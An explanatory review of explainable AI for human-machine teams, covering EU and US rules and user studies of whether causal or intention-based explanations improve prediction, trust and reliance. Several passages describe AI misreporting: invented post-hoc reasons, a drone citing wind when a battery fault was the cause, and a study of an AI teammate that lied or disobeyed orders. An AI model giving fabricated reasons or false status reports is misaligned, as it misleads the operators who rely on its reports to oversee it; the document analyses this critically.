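A company that has to provide explanations might replace its best system with a simpler one. Robbins worries that a general duty to explain would force designers to do this even where nobody needs an explanation. But the loss in accuracy may be smaller than he fears, since according to Buijsman, studies have not found that more explainable systems are consistently less accurate. A regulator would need to compare the systems available for each task, and might sometimes find that the explainable one does just as well.

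The National Academies committee doubts whether anyone can explain deep learning "on a deep, causal level". It suggests that people may eventually have to ask when they are justified in using such systems without an explanation.

The other danger is that a company keeps its opaque system and adds a program that writes plausible reasons for the system's decisions. This would be cheap, and customers might like it. The drone could report wind as the cause every time it returned early, and most of its partners would never check. A duty to explain encourages invented explanations unless it also requires someone to test them. The danger is greater because, as the committee notes, explanations can lead people to rely too much on a machine even when they contain no meaningful new information.

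*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, defends explanations that only approximate how a system reached its output. It argues that they can still help people understand how the system behaves, make clinician-AI teams more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. This is a fair reply if somebody has measured how close the approximation is, but it doesn't apply to a reason that a program made up to satisfy a rule.

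Buijsman proposes arranging the work so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. One system for diagnosing sepsis suggests possible explanations for a patient's symptoms and further tests to run. The doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it by citing them. In another case, a health insurer's AI approves claims that it scores above a threshold. Employees decide the remaining claims without AI advice, so someone can explain every rejection.

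A search team could do something similar. A neural network could mark patches of hillside that might contain a person, and a rescuer could examine the images and decide where to send a crew. She could explain her choice by pointing to a red jacket beside a stream, but not why the network had failed to mark another patch, because she would never have looked at it.

The approach is also less useful when the machine acts by itself, because nobody reviews the drone's decision beforehand when it turns back. Designers could instead use an explicit battery rule for that decision and use a neural network only for image recognition.

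### What EU and US rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main design requirements to high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that human overseers can understand their capacities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them.

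Article 86 lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision that relied on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must believe it significantly harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is for people such as rejected loan applicants, and it would not help a teammate who wants to know what a machine is about to do.

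In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the postponement the most consequential change in the Omnibus.

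Another law firm, Cobalt, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August 2026. These duties mainly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content, and have little to do with explaining decisions.

The Act would cover few of the machine teammates discussed so far. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover an uncrewed wingman. It leaves civilian drones mostly to aviation law, so Articles 13 and 14 would not directly bind the maker of the rescue drone. For AI inside other products, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The 2026 amendments narrowed this term to exclude AI that the provider intends only for purposes such as convenience or better performance.

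The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. The directive also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions. It does not require a weapon to explain each decision to its operator, so it is close to what the sceptics recommend.

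The department also adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, one of which is that AI should be traceable. Under this principle, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how to operate it, and the department should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A drone unit could probably meet this principle with good training and records, even if its drones could not explain why they had turned back.

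None of these texts requires causal language. Article 86 comes closest, because the main elements of a decision could include the factors that made the difference. But an organisation might also answer by stating its aims and the criteria it applied.

### What a workable requirement could specify

A rule on explanations would work better if it started by listing the actions that need one. Designers told only to make machines explainable would have to guess what counts as explainable. For a machine teammate, the list might include abandoning part of an agreed plan, refusing an instruction, handing over control, and any action that could injure someone. The machine could log routine adjustments without notifying anyone.

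The rule would also have to name the audience. Kong and colleagues separate ordinary users from skilled operators such as pilots, and both from developers and regulators. They expect ordinary users to need simple explanations, operators to need detailed information about their field, and developers to need information about the model itself. For the search drone, a rule might divide the work like this:

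| When | Who receives it | What they learn | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | The operator | What makes the drone turn back, and its known weaknesses | Ask her to predict what it will do in sample cases |
| During the flight | The partner on the ground | Its state, its next step and any urgent warning | Time how long she takes to understand and respond |
| After the flight | The operator, engineers and any investigators | What made the difference to its decision | Rerun the decision with that factor changed |
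| After a complaint | The person affected | The drone's part in the decision and the main reasons for it | Have an independent reviewer compare the answer with the records |

Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton propose that a separate AI, a "mediating explainer", prepare these different versions. It would collect information from several machines and adapt it for operators, organisations and the public. They have not yet tested the idea, and they acknowledge that people would also have to decide whether to trust the explainer.

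A rule of this kind would not need to prescribe causal wording. It could let the drone report "Returning to recharge" during the flight, but require that any reason it gives afterwards pass a causal test. If the drone gives the headwind as its reason, testers would rerun the decision in still air and also change any second factor that would have been enough by itself to make the drone return. The rule could set a pass mark, such as 95 correct reasons out of 100 sampled decisions. A machine that failed could still show its state and give warnings, but its maker could not present its messages as reasons for what it did.

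Testers would have to repeat these checks after software updates, since engineers can change a system remotely with little notice to its operator, as the National Academies committee warns. The committee also raises a problem specific to military teams, where a machine may have to withhold part of its reasoning from a partner who isn't cleared to know it. Nobody yet knows how this affects the people who work with the machine. A military version of the rule could require the machine to disclose that it has left something out, so that its partner doesn't mistake a partial explanation for a complete one.

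## Whether causal explanations improve understanding and trust

Requiring machines to explain themselves is worthwhile only if the explanations change what their human partners know or do. Most researchers have tested this with online volunteers, who watch a machine, read its explanations and then answer questions. The results depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

### Four ways to judge an explanation

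Researchers use four measures of success that readers often run together.

| Measure | How to test it with the search drone | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask the partner whether the message was complete and detailed enough | She may like a message that teaches her nothing |
| Prediction | Show her new flights and ask whether the drone will turn back | She may foresee a bad decision without seeing that it is bad |
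| Stated trust | Ask her how reliable she thinks the drone is | She may be wrong, or may act differently from what she says |
| Reliance that matches reliability | Count how often she follows the drone's advice when it is right and when it is wrong | A short test may contain too little wrong advice to count |

Suppose the drone reports the headwind as the cause of every early return, even those caused by a failing battery cell. Its partner might find the message clear, correctly predict that the drone will return early on windy days, and say she trusts it. She might then launch the faulty drone on the next calm day. The drone would do well on three of the measures but fail on the one that affects the missing walker.

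In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) recommend measuring trust with both a questionnaire and a record of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot. A single trust score can also hide changes that cancel out. If an explanation raised the partner's trust in the drone's steering but lowered her trust in its camera, her overall score might not change.

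### Predicting the machine's next move

The best evidence for causal explanation comes from the StarCraft II experiment by Madumal and colleagues, whose method explains an action by tracing what it leads to. They recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly into four groups, all of which watched clips of a machine playing the game. The first group got no explanations, and the second read which variable an action would probably increase. The third read the method's ordinary causal explanations, and the fourth read a more detailed version that included the machine's smallest actions.

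While watching five clips, participants could ask why the machine had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the machine would do next by choosing from a short list. In four of these, the machine followed a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers. In the other four, they had to combine chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

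| Group | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.24 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Ordinary causal explanation | 10.90 | 5.45 |

The last column is based on a second scoring, in which "I don't know" earned no points. With the ordinary causal explanations, people correctly predicted about one more clip in eight than the comparison groups did. The gain was statistically significant against both groups, but its size is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. The 95 per cent interval for the gain over no explanation runs from 0.5 to 4.3 points, or about a quarter of a clip to two clips. People given the detailed version did not do significantly better than either comparison group, so the extra causal detail brought no visible benefit.

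It is less clear that the causal information produced this result. The causal explanations stated the goal of each action as well as its immediate effect. The group that read about relevant variables learned an effect, but not how it served the machine's goal. The result could therefore also support stating intentions. To settle this, a researcher would need another group that read only the goal.

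Among the 30 people who read ordinary causal explanations, those who asked more questions did not score noticeably better. If the explanations taught people how the machine worked, we might expect those who read more of them to score higher. But the group was too small to rule out such an effect, and one good explanation may have been enough.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested the wording of an explanation. Their participants saw an app judge whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read that Zoe was under the limit "because she drank few units of alcohol". Others read that she would have been over it "if she had drunk more units of alcohol". Both explanations name a factor on which the app's decision depended, so the study compared two ways of stating a cause,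 although Celar and Byrne call only the first causal. Other participants saw the same cases disguised as an unfamiliar task, in which an app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle.

In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They found the counterfactual wording more helpful, but predicted equally well with either wording. They were right 66 per cent of the time about alcohol but only 56 per cent of the time about chemicals, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

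The task was hard because Celar and Byrne chose cases close to the legal limit, and each explanation mentioned only one of the five factors the app used. They had no group without explanations, so their results can't show how much either wording helped. They cite an earlier study by Warren and colleagues that included plain descriptions for comparison, and say it found a trend towards better predictions with both wordings.

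In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Here, people's decisions agreed with the app's correct ones more often when it used the counterfactual wording. But the counterfactual wording did better by more than five percentage points on only eight of the 16 cases, and the "because" wording did better by that much on six.

The difference seems to depend on which sentence mentions the danger. People learned more from "would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach" when the drinker was under the limit, and from "was over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach" when he was over it. If this carries over to drones, "I would have run short of charge in a stronger wind" should prepare the partner better for the next launch after a successful flight than "I had enough charge because the wind was light".

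This pattern came from a closer look at the results, and Celar and Byrne had not predicted it, so it needs a new test. The wording also made no difference in two further experiments, in which the app's decisions and explanations were wrong.

### Liking an explanation

The StarCraft players were poor judges of how much they had learned. Those who read ordinary causal explanations predicted the machine's behaviour better than those who read about relevant variables, but they were not significantly more likely to say that they understood how it worked. They did rate their explanations as more complete, more satisfying and better in detail. In the first alcohol experiment, by contrast, people preferred a wording that did not improve their predictions.

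Other studies of causal explanation measured only what people liked. Nashed and colleagues, whose method finds causes in the machine's own calculation, showed 189 people from the United States and Canada three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each manoeuvre, participants ranked seven explanations of it. Four came from the causal method and three from older methods that pick out important factors by rules of thumb. From most to least popular, the order was:

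1. The causal method, citing either facts about the situation or the value of later states (a tie)
2. An older method, citing facts about the situation
3. The causal method, citing either rewards or probabilities (a tie)
4. An older method, citing rewards
5. An older method, citing probabilities

The causal method beat the older one for each kind of information that both could cite. For example, an older method explained that the car had moved to the right lane because it was in the left lane. People preferred the causal method's explanation, which added that the car was two seconds from a collision in the left lane and that the right lane was empty. However, the older method that cited facts still beat the causal method when the latter cited rewards or probabilities. Choosing the right kind of information can therefore matter more than finding the causes rigorously.

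All seven explanations used the word "because", so participants probably took each one as a statement of cause. The study shows that people prefer well-chosen causes to badly chosen ones, but it didn't test whether they prefer causes to a statement of what the car will do next.

The user study of CEMA, the method that replays traffic scenes in simulation, has a similar gap. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 200 people in the United States to rate explanations of a self-driving car on a five-point scale. For each of four scenes, participants saw ten explanations drawn at random from a pool of 30, which contained five by CEMA and the 25 best-rated explanations written by ordinary people. When CEMA's explanations were unmarked, they scored on average 0.22 points higher than the human ones. When they were in bold type, the two kinds scored about the same.

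That is a good result for a program that builds its sentences from fixed rules, since its explanations were compared with the best human ones. But people writing about a car also mention causes and purposes, so the study again compared similar kinds of explanation. The 2025 study by Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues comes closer to testing causes against intentions. Its raters scored answers about purpose and answers about influences almost equally.

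### Saying that one trusts the machine

Madumal and colleagues expected people who understood the StarCraft machine better to trust it more. At the end of the experiment, participants rated whether they felt confident in the machine and whether it was predictable, reliable and safe. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that trust may need longer to develop, or that their machine may not have been a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, the lack of a difference would be a success, because learning more about a weak player is no reason to trust it.

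The CEMA study found a rise in trust. Half the participants answered nine questions about trust before reading any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. The second group's ratings averaged 0.11 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. For comparison, the researchers' estimate for previous experience with self-driving vehicles was 0.33.

This rise should not be credited to CEMA's causal explanations alone. CEMA wrote only five of the 30 explanations for each scene, so a typical participant read one or two of its explanations and eight or nine by people. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, whereas ratings of the human explanations had little relation to trust. But participants who already trusted self-driving cars may have rated CEMA's explanations more generously.

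Trust stayed low even after the explanations, and several participants said this was because they wanted cars to drive more cautiously. In one scene, the car entered a junction without giving way because it had inferred that another driver was stopping. CEMA truthfully explained that stopping would have made the journey longer. A passenger who would rather have a more cautious car than a shorter journey might reasonably trust the car less after hearing this.

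Shin (2021), in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, studied trust in a much less risky setting, recommendations of news articles. Shin found that explaining why a service recommended an article led users to trust it, and that "causability", meaning how far users can understand the explanation, gave them emotional confidence. A user could still feel that she understood an explanation that named the wrong cause. Shin's findings give designers a reason to make explanations easy to follow, but they don't show that users' trust matched the quality of the recommendations.

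Explanations can raise or lower trust depending on what the machine has to explain. In an online experiment with 156 participants, reported in *"I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain"*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues found that explanations raised trust when an AI teammate had disobeyed a human order but lowered it when the AI had lied.

One plausible reason is that an explanation of disobedience can reveal a shared goal. If a drone refuses an order to enter sector 4 and explains that it would have crashed before finding anyone, its partner learns that it was protecting the search. If the drone told her that its battery was empty when it wasn't, an explanation of the lie confirms that she can't rely on its reports, and she is right to trust it less. A designer who judged explanations only by trust scores would therefore have the machine hide its lies.

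### Following advice that is wrong

The evidence for explanations is weakest on reliance, the measure that matters most for safety. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) recommend tailoring explanations to the user and the situation, but also warn that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations.

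A study could miss this problem. Suppose the drone advises its partner 100 times on whether to launch or wait, and is right 80 times.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows (of 80) | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong advice she follows (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| All advice she follows (of 100) | 68 | 88 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 72 |

She decides correctly when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so she is correct 60 + 12 = 72 times without explanations and 70 + 2 = 72 times with them. A researcher who counted only how often she followed the advice would report an improvement from 68 to 88, even though she made no more correct decisions and now follows almost all the wrong advice. If following wrong advice to launch can destroy a drone and following wrong advice to wait wastes ten minutes, she could easily be worse off.

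A better test compares how often the human partner follows right advice with how often she follows wrong advice. Explanations improve her reliance on the system only if they widen the gap between these rates. Without explanations, she follows right advice 75 per cent of the time and wrong advice 40 per cent of the time, a gap of 35 percentage points. With explanations, the rates are 87.5 and 90 per cent, so she can no longer tell right advice from wrong.

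A causal explanation might help a human partner judge a drone's advice if she can check the stated cause. If the drone advises her to wait because of a headwind, she can look at the trees, and if they are still, she has grounds to reject the advice. If it cites a fault in its own navigation software, she can't check this and may accept the advice because the reason sounds technical. This suggests that the benefit depends on whether the partner can observe the cause. None of the studies of causal explanation discussed here varied this factor.

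Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *Trust calibration within a human-robot team* (2016) describes an early test of explanations in something like a team. People worked with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for danger, and decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took time to put on, so following every warning slowed them down. The researchers reported that explanations improved both trust and the team's performance.

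They measured trust by asking participants and by compliance, which Sanneman and Shah describe as the number of a participant's decisions that matched the robot's. Compliance alone has the same weakness as the example above, because it counts agreement with a mistaken robot as trust. The improvement in team performance is therefore more reassuring, since a person who follows bad warnings or ignores good ones loses time or gets hurt.

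Wang, Pynadath and Hill used the type of explanation that ranked last in the highway study by Nashed and colleagues. It gives the machine's estimates of how likely different events are, which people often find hard to use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), another study of people working with AI agents, likewise reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and a low ranking from spectators doesn't prove that an explanation is useless to a teammate. Someone deciding whether to put on a mask might well use a probability that a passenger watching a lane change would find irrelevant.

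### From online volunteers to trained teams

The StarCraft experiment took about 40 minutes and Celar and Byrne's first experiment about 15. Most of the volunteers in these studies watched a machine without having to work with it, and misunderstanding it harmed nobody. Trained operators differ from these volunteers in ways that could make explanations more or less useful.

An expert already knows a great deal, so an explanation has less to teach her. In the first alcohol experiment, people predicted the familiar app about 10 percentage points better than the unfamiliar one, while the choice of wording made no difference. For a rescue service, a day's training on batteries and wind might therefore improve predictions more than any change to the drone's messages. Madumal and colleagues found no link between participants' experience of StarCraft and their scores, but this is weak evidence about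 experts because participants rated their experience at only 2 out of 5 on average and the researchers had simplified the game.

An operator who works with the same machine for months can test its explanations against what happens and notice, for example, that a drone cites wind as a cause even on calm days. Explanations may help her more than they help a volunteer who sees five clips, or she may stop reading them by the second week, and short experiments can't show which.

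The results also come from a selected group of volunteers. In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne excluded 36 people who failed checks of attention or memory and another 49 who held strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. Excluding people with such views was sensible, because those who would refuse to drive in every case can't show whether an explanation helped them. But the exclusions removed a third of the participants, including some of the most cautious. A rescue service can't exclude its cautious or distracted crew members, and they may respond differently to the same message.

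These differences affect the size of an effect more than its existence. Causal explanations that include goals can probably help new operators predict an unfamiliar machine too, since new operators start out knowing about as little as the volunteers did. This evidence makes it reasonable to use such explanations in training, but it gives much less reason to expect them to improve an experienced operator's decisions about when to overrule the machine.

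Researchers could test whether causal explanations help by training operators on one machine and giving different groups different messages about the same decisions: the cause alone, the goal alone, both, or only the machine's current state. They would then compare how often each group followed right and wrong advice. A drone that gives good advice 95 per cent of the time makes about one mistake in 20 flights, so an afternoon's experiment would include too few mistakes to learn from. If the researchers staged more, the operators would rightly start to treat the drone as unreliable, and the experiment would no longer show how they respond to a reliable one. The researchers would therefore have to follow working teams for hundreds of flights, or accept that a short experiment can test the explanations only when the machine makes mistakes more often than its partners will usually see.

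## Whether explanations help people and machines act together

A person working with a machine has to read its explanations while doing her own work, and the machine keeps moving while she reads. Volunteers who only watch a machine can give its explanations their full attention, so several research teams have instead had people share a task with a machine and measured how much the pair got done.

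### Two cooks in one kitchen

Le Guillou and colleagues tested intention-based explanations with a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A person controlled one cook and a simple planning program controlled the other. To fill an order for two onions and a tomato, the cooks had to carry each ingredient to a pot, start the cooking, fetch a dish and take the meal to the serving area. They had to coordinate both what they made and where they moved.

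After three practice games, sixty people each played 50 games lasting 50 seconds each. Half saw the agent's intentions on the screen, from its overall goal down to its next movement, while the other half saw only the kitchen. At the end, everyone rated their agreement with 23 statements about the agent and the teamwork.

| Measure | With intentions shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's perceived contribution | Higher | 0.019 |
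| Trust in the agent | Higher | 0.028 |
| Key presses | Fewer | 0.046 |
| Perceived fluency of the teamwork | Perhaps higher | 0.056 |
| Score | No significant difference | 0.370 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. Le Guillou and colleagues counted anything below 0.05 as significant. But they compared the groups on four questionnaire scales, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction for four comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither the trust result nor the contribution result would meet. The rise in trust is plausible but needs to be replicated.

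It is also unclear whether the rise in trust was good. Both groups played with the same agent and scored about the same, so if one group trusted it more, at least one group misjudged it. The display changed people's estimates of the agent's contribution more than it changed the contribution itself.

People who knew what the agent was about to do pressed fewer keys, perhaps because they wasted fewer movements or perhaps because they left the work to it. Le Guillou and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the number of useful actions, such as filling a pot or delivering a meal, did not fall. Still, the teams did not produce more meals.

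The game itself may explain why. Scores tended to be higher among people who pressed more keys and lower among those who thought the agent had contributed more. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that working alone was a better strategy than trying to coordinate with this agent. If so, even a perfect display of the agent's intentions could not have raised scores much. The researchers propose repeating the test with a better agent or in kitchens where the cooks have to cooperate.

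The control group saw no explanation, so a causal message such as "The pot is empty, so I am fetching an onion" might have raised trust just as much.

### Building a house with a robot helper

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, came closer to comparing intentions with causes. They paired people with an unfamiliar robot in Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and build with them. Each pair had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The robot could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build.

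The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no checks that end in an action. A tree might check whether the shared chest held enough wood, for example, and send the robot to chop more if it didn't. Paleja and colleagues compared three displays:

- no explanation
- a short status phrase giving the outcome of the robot's decision
- the whole tree, with the current path highlighted

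The status phrase resembles a statement of intention. The tree is closer to a causal explanation, because readers can use it to work out which change would have led to a different action. Everyone could see the game from the robot's point of view, so even people who received no explanation knew where the robot was and what it was carrying.

In a first study, 48 people watched recorded games, which the researchers stopped every two minutes to ask questions. Both explanations helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the robot would do next.

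In a second study, 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house with the robot three times, once with each display. Paleja and colleagues sorted them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how long each person took to build the house alone beforehand. The novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own decisions.

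The tree made spectators better at predicting the robot but didn't make either group of players faster. The results of the StarCraft experiment by Madumal and colleagues may therefore not carry over to teamwork, because its participants never played alongside the machine. A partner may understand a machine better but still lose more time reading the explanation than she gains from it. In Minecraft, the tree also changed as the building moved through five phases, so players who had learned one tree had to read another.

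These results don't show that stating intentions generally works better than stating causes, because the tree took more reading than the phrase, and a short causal sentence might have worked as well. The groups were also small, and Paleja and colleagues divided participants into experts and novices only after seeing the building times. But the experiment does show that designers can't rely on what users like. Both experts and novices rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed the tree, even though explanations slowed the experts down.

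### Showing people the machine's guess about their goal

A human partner might coordinate better if she knew what the machine assumed she was doing. If a drone wrongly assumes she is heading for sector 3, she could correct it before it flies there. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested this idea with 279 people.

Each participant walked a "worker" across a grid to one of several numbered stations. An AI "fetcher" had to work out which station the worker was heading for, collect the matching tool and bring it there, in as few steps as possible. One group never saw the fetcher's guesses. A second always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, and a third could press a button to see them. Everyone played each of four scenarios three times.

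The display had no detectable effect on the number of steps (p = 0.965) or the time taken (p = 0.928). It also did not significantly change people's satisfaction or how demanding they found the task.

The fetcher may have been too easy to understand for a display to add much, since players could read the same information from its movements. Whenever the worker stepped away from a station, the program multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the others. The fetcher set off once a station's probability passed 0.95. When two equally likely stations remained, one step away from either lowered its weight from 0.5 to 0.025 and raised the other's probability to 0.5 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.952. One clear step was therefore enough to send the fetcher to the other station, and the player could see it respond. About 65 per cent of participants described it as following the worker's direction.

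Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing the guesses improved how people perceived the collaboration. They base this on participants' written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Among people who never saw the guesses, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the fetcher, while 49 per cent of those who always saw them described trying to influence it. These answers suggest that the display changed how people thought about the task, but they are weak evidence that people enjoyed the teamwork more, because satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly.

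Other experiments have found a similar gap between how people feel about a collaboration and how well it performs. Amitai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, in which people controlled a robot's movements from a distance. Sharing intentions raised trust and made the collaboration feel better, but did not significantly improve performance.

In *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, Guan (2024) tested explanations in a simulated search and rescue. The agent told 20 people how much it trusted them and how that affected its decisions, and described only its behaviour to another 20. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or team performance. Groups of 20 can miss a moderate effect, but a rescue service would want better evidence before adopting such explanations.

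### Approving a plan before the machine acts

Explanations have improved performance more when the machine waits for a person's decision. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent that recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the fuller displays added the agent's reasoning and its uncertainty.

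The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander wanted. An operator who always followed it would have had plenty of room to improve. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two further studies, also reports that performance improved without workload necessarily rising. In those studies, trust rose as the display showed more, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

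More reasoning isn't always better, however. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, asked people to supervise a convoy of three vehicles, watch its cameras for threats and answer messages from a commander. When the map showed a possible danger ahead, an agent called RoboLeader suggested another route, and the person accepted or rejected it. The suggestion was right only 66 per cent of the time. Different groups saw different amounts of reasoning:

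1. A notice that RoboLeader recommended a new route
2. The same notice with the reason for the change
3. The notice and the reason, with the time at which RoboLeader had received the information

The researchers looked for complacency, which is going along with automation without checking it properly. They measured it mainly by counting how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

In the first experiment, which 60 people completed, participants knew about dangers on the current route but nothing about the alternative. Giving the reason reduced complacency. When the agent also said how old its information was, complacency rose again, and people performed worse and were worse at judging how far to trust the agent. Knowing the information's age does not tell a person whether the danger has passed. If the drone reported "Headwind, measured 20 minutes ago", its partner would still have to decide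 whether the wind had dropped, while doing everything else. The result is still surprising, because old information is less reliable and a supervisor should want to know its age.

In a second experiment, people could also see dangers on the alternative route. This time, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes for themselves. The extra detail about time still seemed to encourage complacency, since people decided faster and did worse. Results also varied more from person to person.

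*Agent Reasoning Transparency* counts how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but they can do so for different reasons. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017) used eye movements to explain these errors. People who saw no reasoning were probably not checking the agent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed. The first group therefore needs something to check, and the second needs less to read or more time.

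The type of task may also matter. According to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, Wright later found that transparency increased trust in a robot only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. She concluded that researchers need to determine which tasks require a deeper understanding of a machine's reasoning.

### Plans from language-model agents

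An agent built on a language model can write out its whole plan before it starts, which tells its partner in detail what it intends to do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of how 248 people used such an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including paying a credit-card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

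Three of the six plans were flawed. For example, one plan put two required currency transactions in a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted each plan to lead to the correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan and 81 to 97 per cent trusted each correct one. The average was about 87 per cent in both cases, so these people could not tell good plans from bad ones.

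That comparison makes them look slightly worse than they were, because a flawed plan did not always lead to failure. The agent paid the credit-card bill correctly in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs, despite an imperfect plan. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6 per cent of automatic runs succeeded. When people could check each step of the same plan, 23 per cent succeeded.

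People's edits slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.35 on a five-point quality scale, but made all three correct plans worse. Taking part in either stage also made the work more demanding.

Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues saw a plan, so it can't show whether seeing one helps. It does show that people may find a plausible plan convincing whether or not it is sound, and that a sound plan doesn't guarantee that the machine will follow it well. A drone's partner who reads "Returning to recharge, then searching sector 4" therefore still needs to see where the drone goes. The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models available in 2026, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. People may find a better model's mistakes even harder to spot because it makes fewer of them.

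### Speed, expertise and timing

Set side by side, the experiments suggest that explanations help most when the partner has a decision to make and time to make it.

| Shared task | When people saw the information | Could they veto the action? | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | During the action | No | No significant change |
| House building | During the action | No | Novices faster with a short phrase; experts slower with explanations |
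| Fetching tools | During the action | No | No significant change |
| Missions for several vehicles | Before the action | Yes | Better with more transparency |
| Rerouting a convoy | Before the action | Yes | Less complacency with a reason in the first experiment; worse performance with its age added |
| Everyday jobs | Before the action | Only in some groups | Not tested, because everyone saw the plan |

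Speed may not be the reason explanations helped in the slow tasks and not in the fast ones, because people's roles also differed. The operators in the vehicle experiments could use an explanation to reject a bad recommendation and directly improve the result, whereas a cook who learned that the agent was fetching an onion could only work around it. The people with a veto also had time to think, so these studies can't separate the effect of having a veto from the effect of speed.

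The difference supports Le Guillou and colleagues' distinction between machines that recommend and machines that act beside a person, since performance improved most clearly in tasks where the machine made recommendations. The gains also suggest that explanations could be more useful during shared action if the machine gave them before it acted. The drone could say, "Headwind. I will turn back in 30 seconds unless you overrule me." Its partner could then use the reason to decide whether to overrule it. This works only when the drone has charge to spare, and the partner would soon tire of being asked about every small correction.

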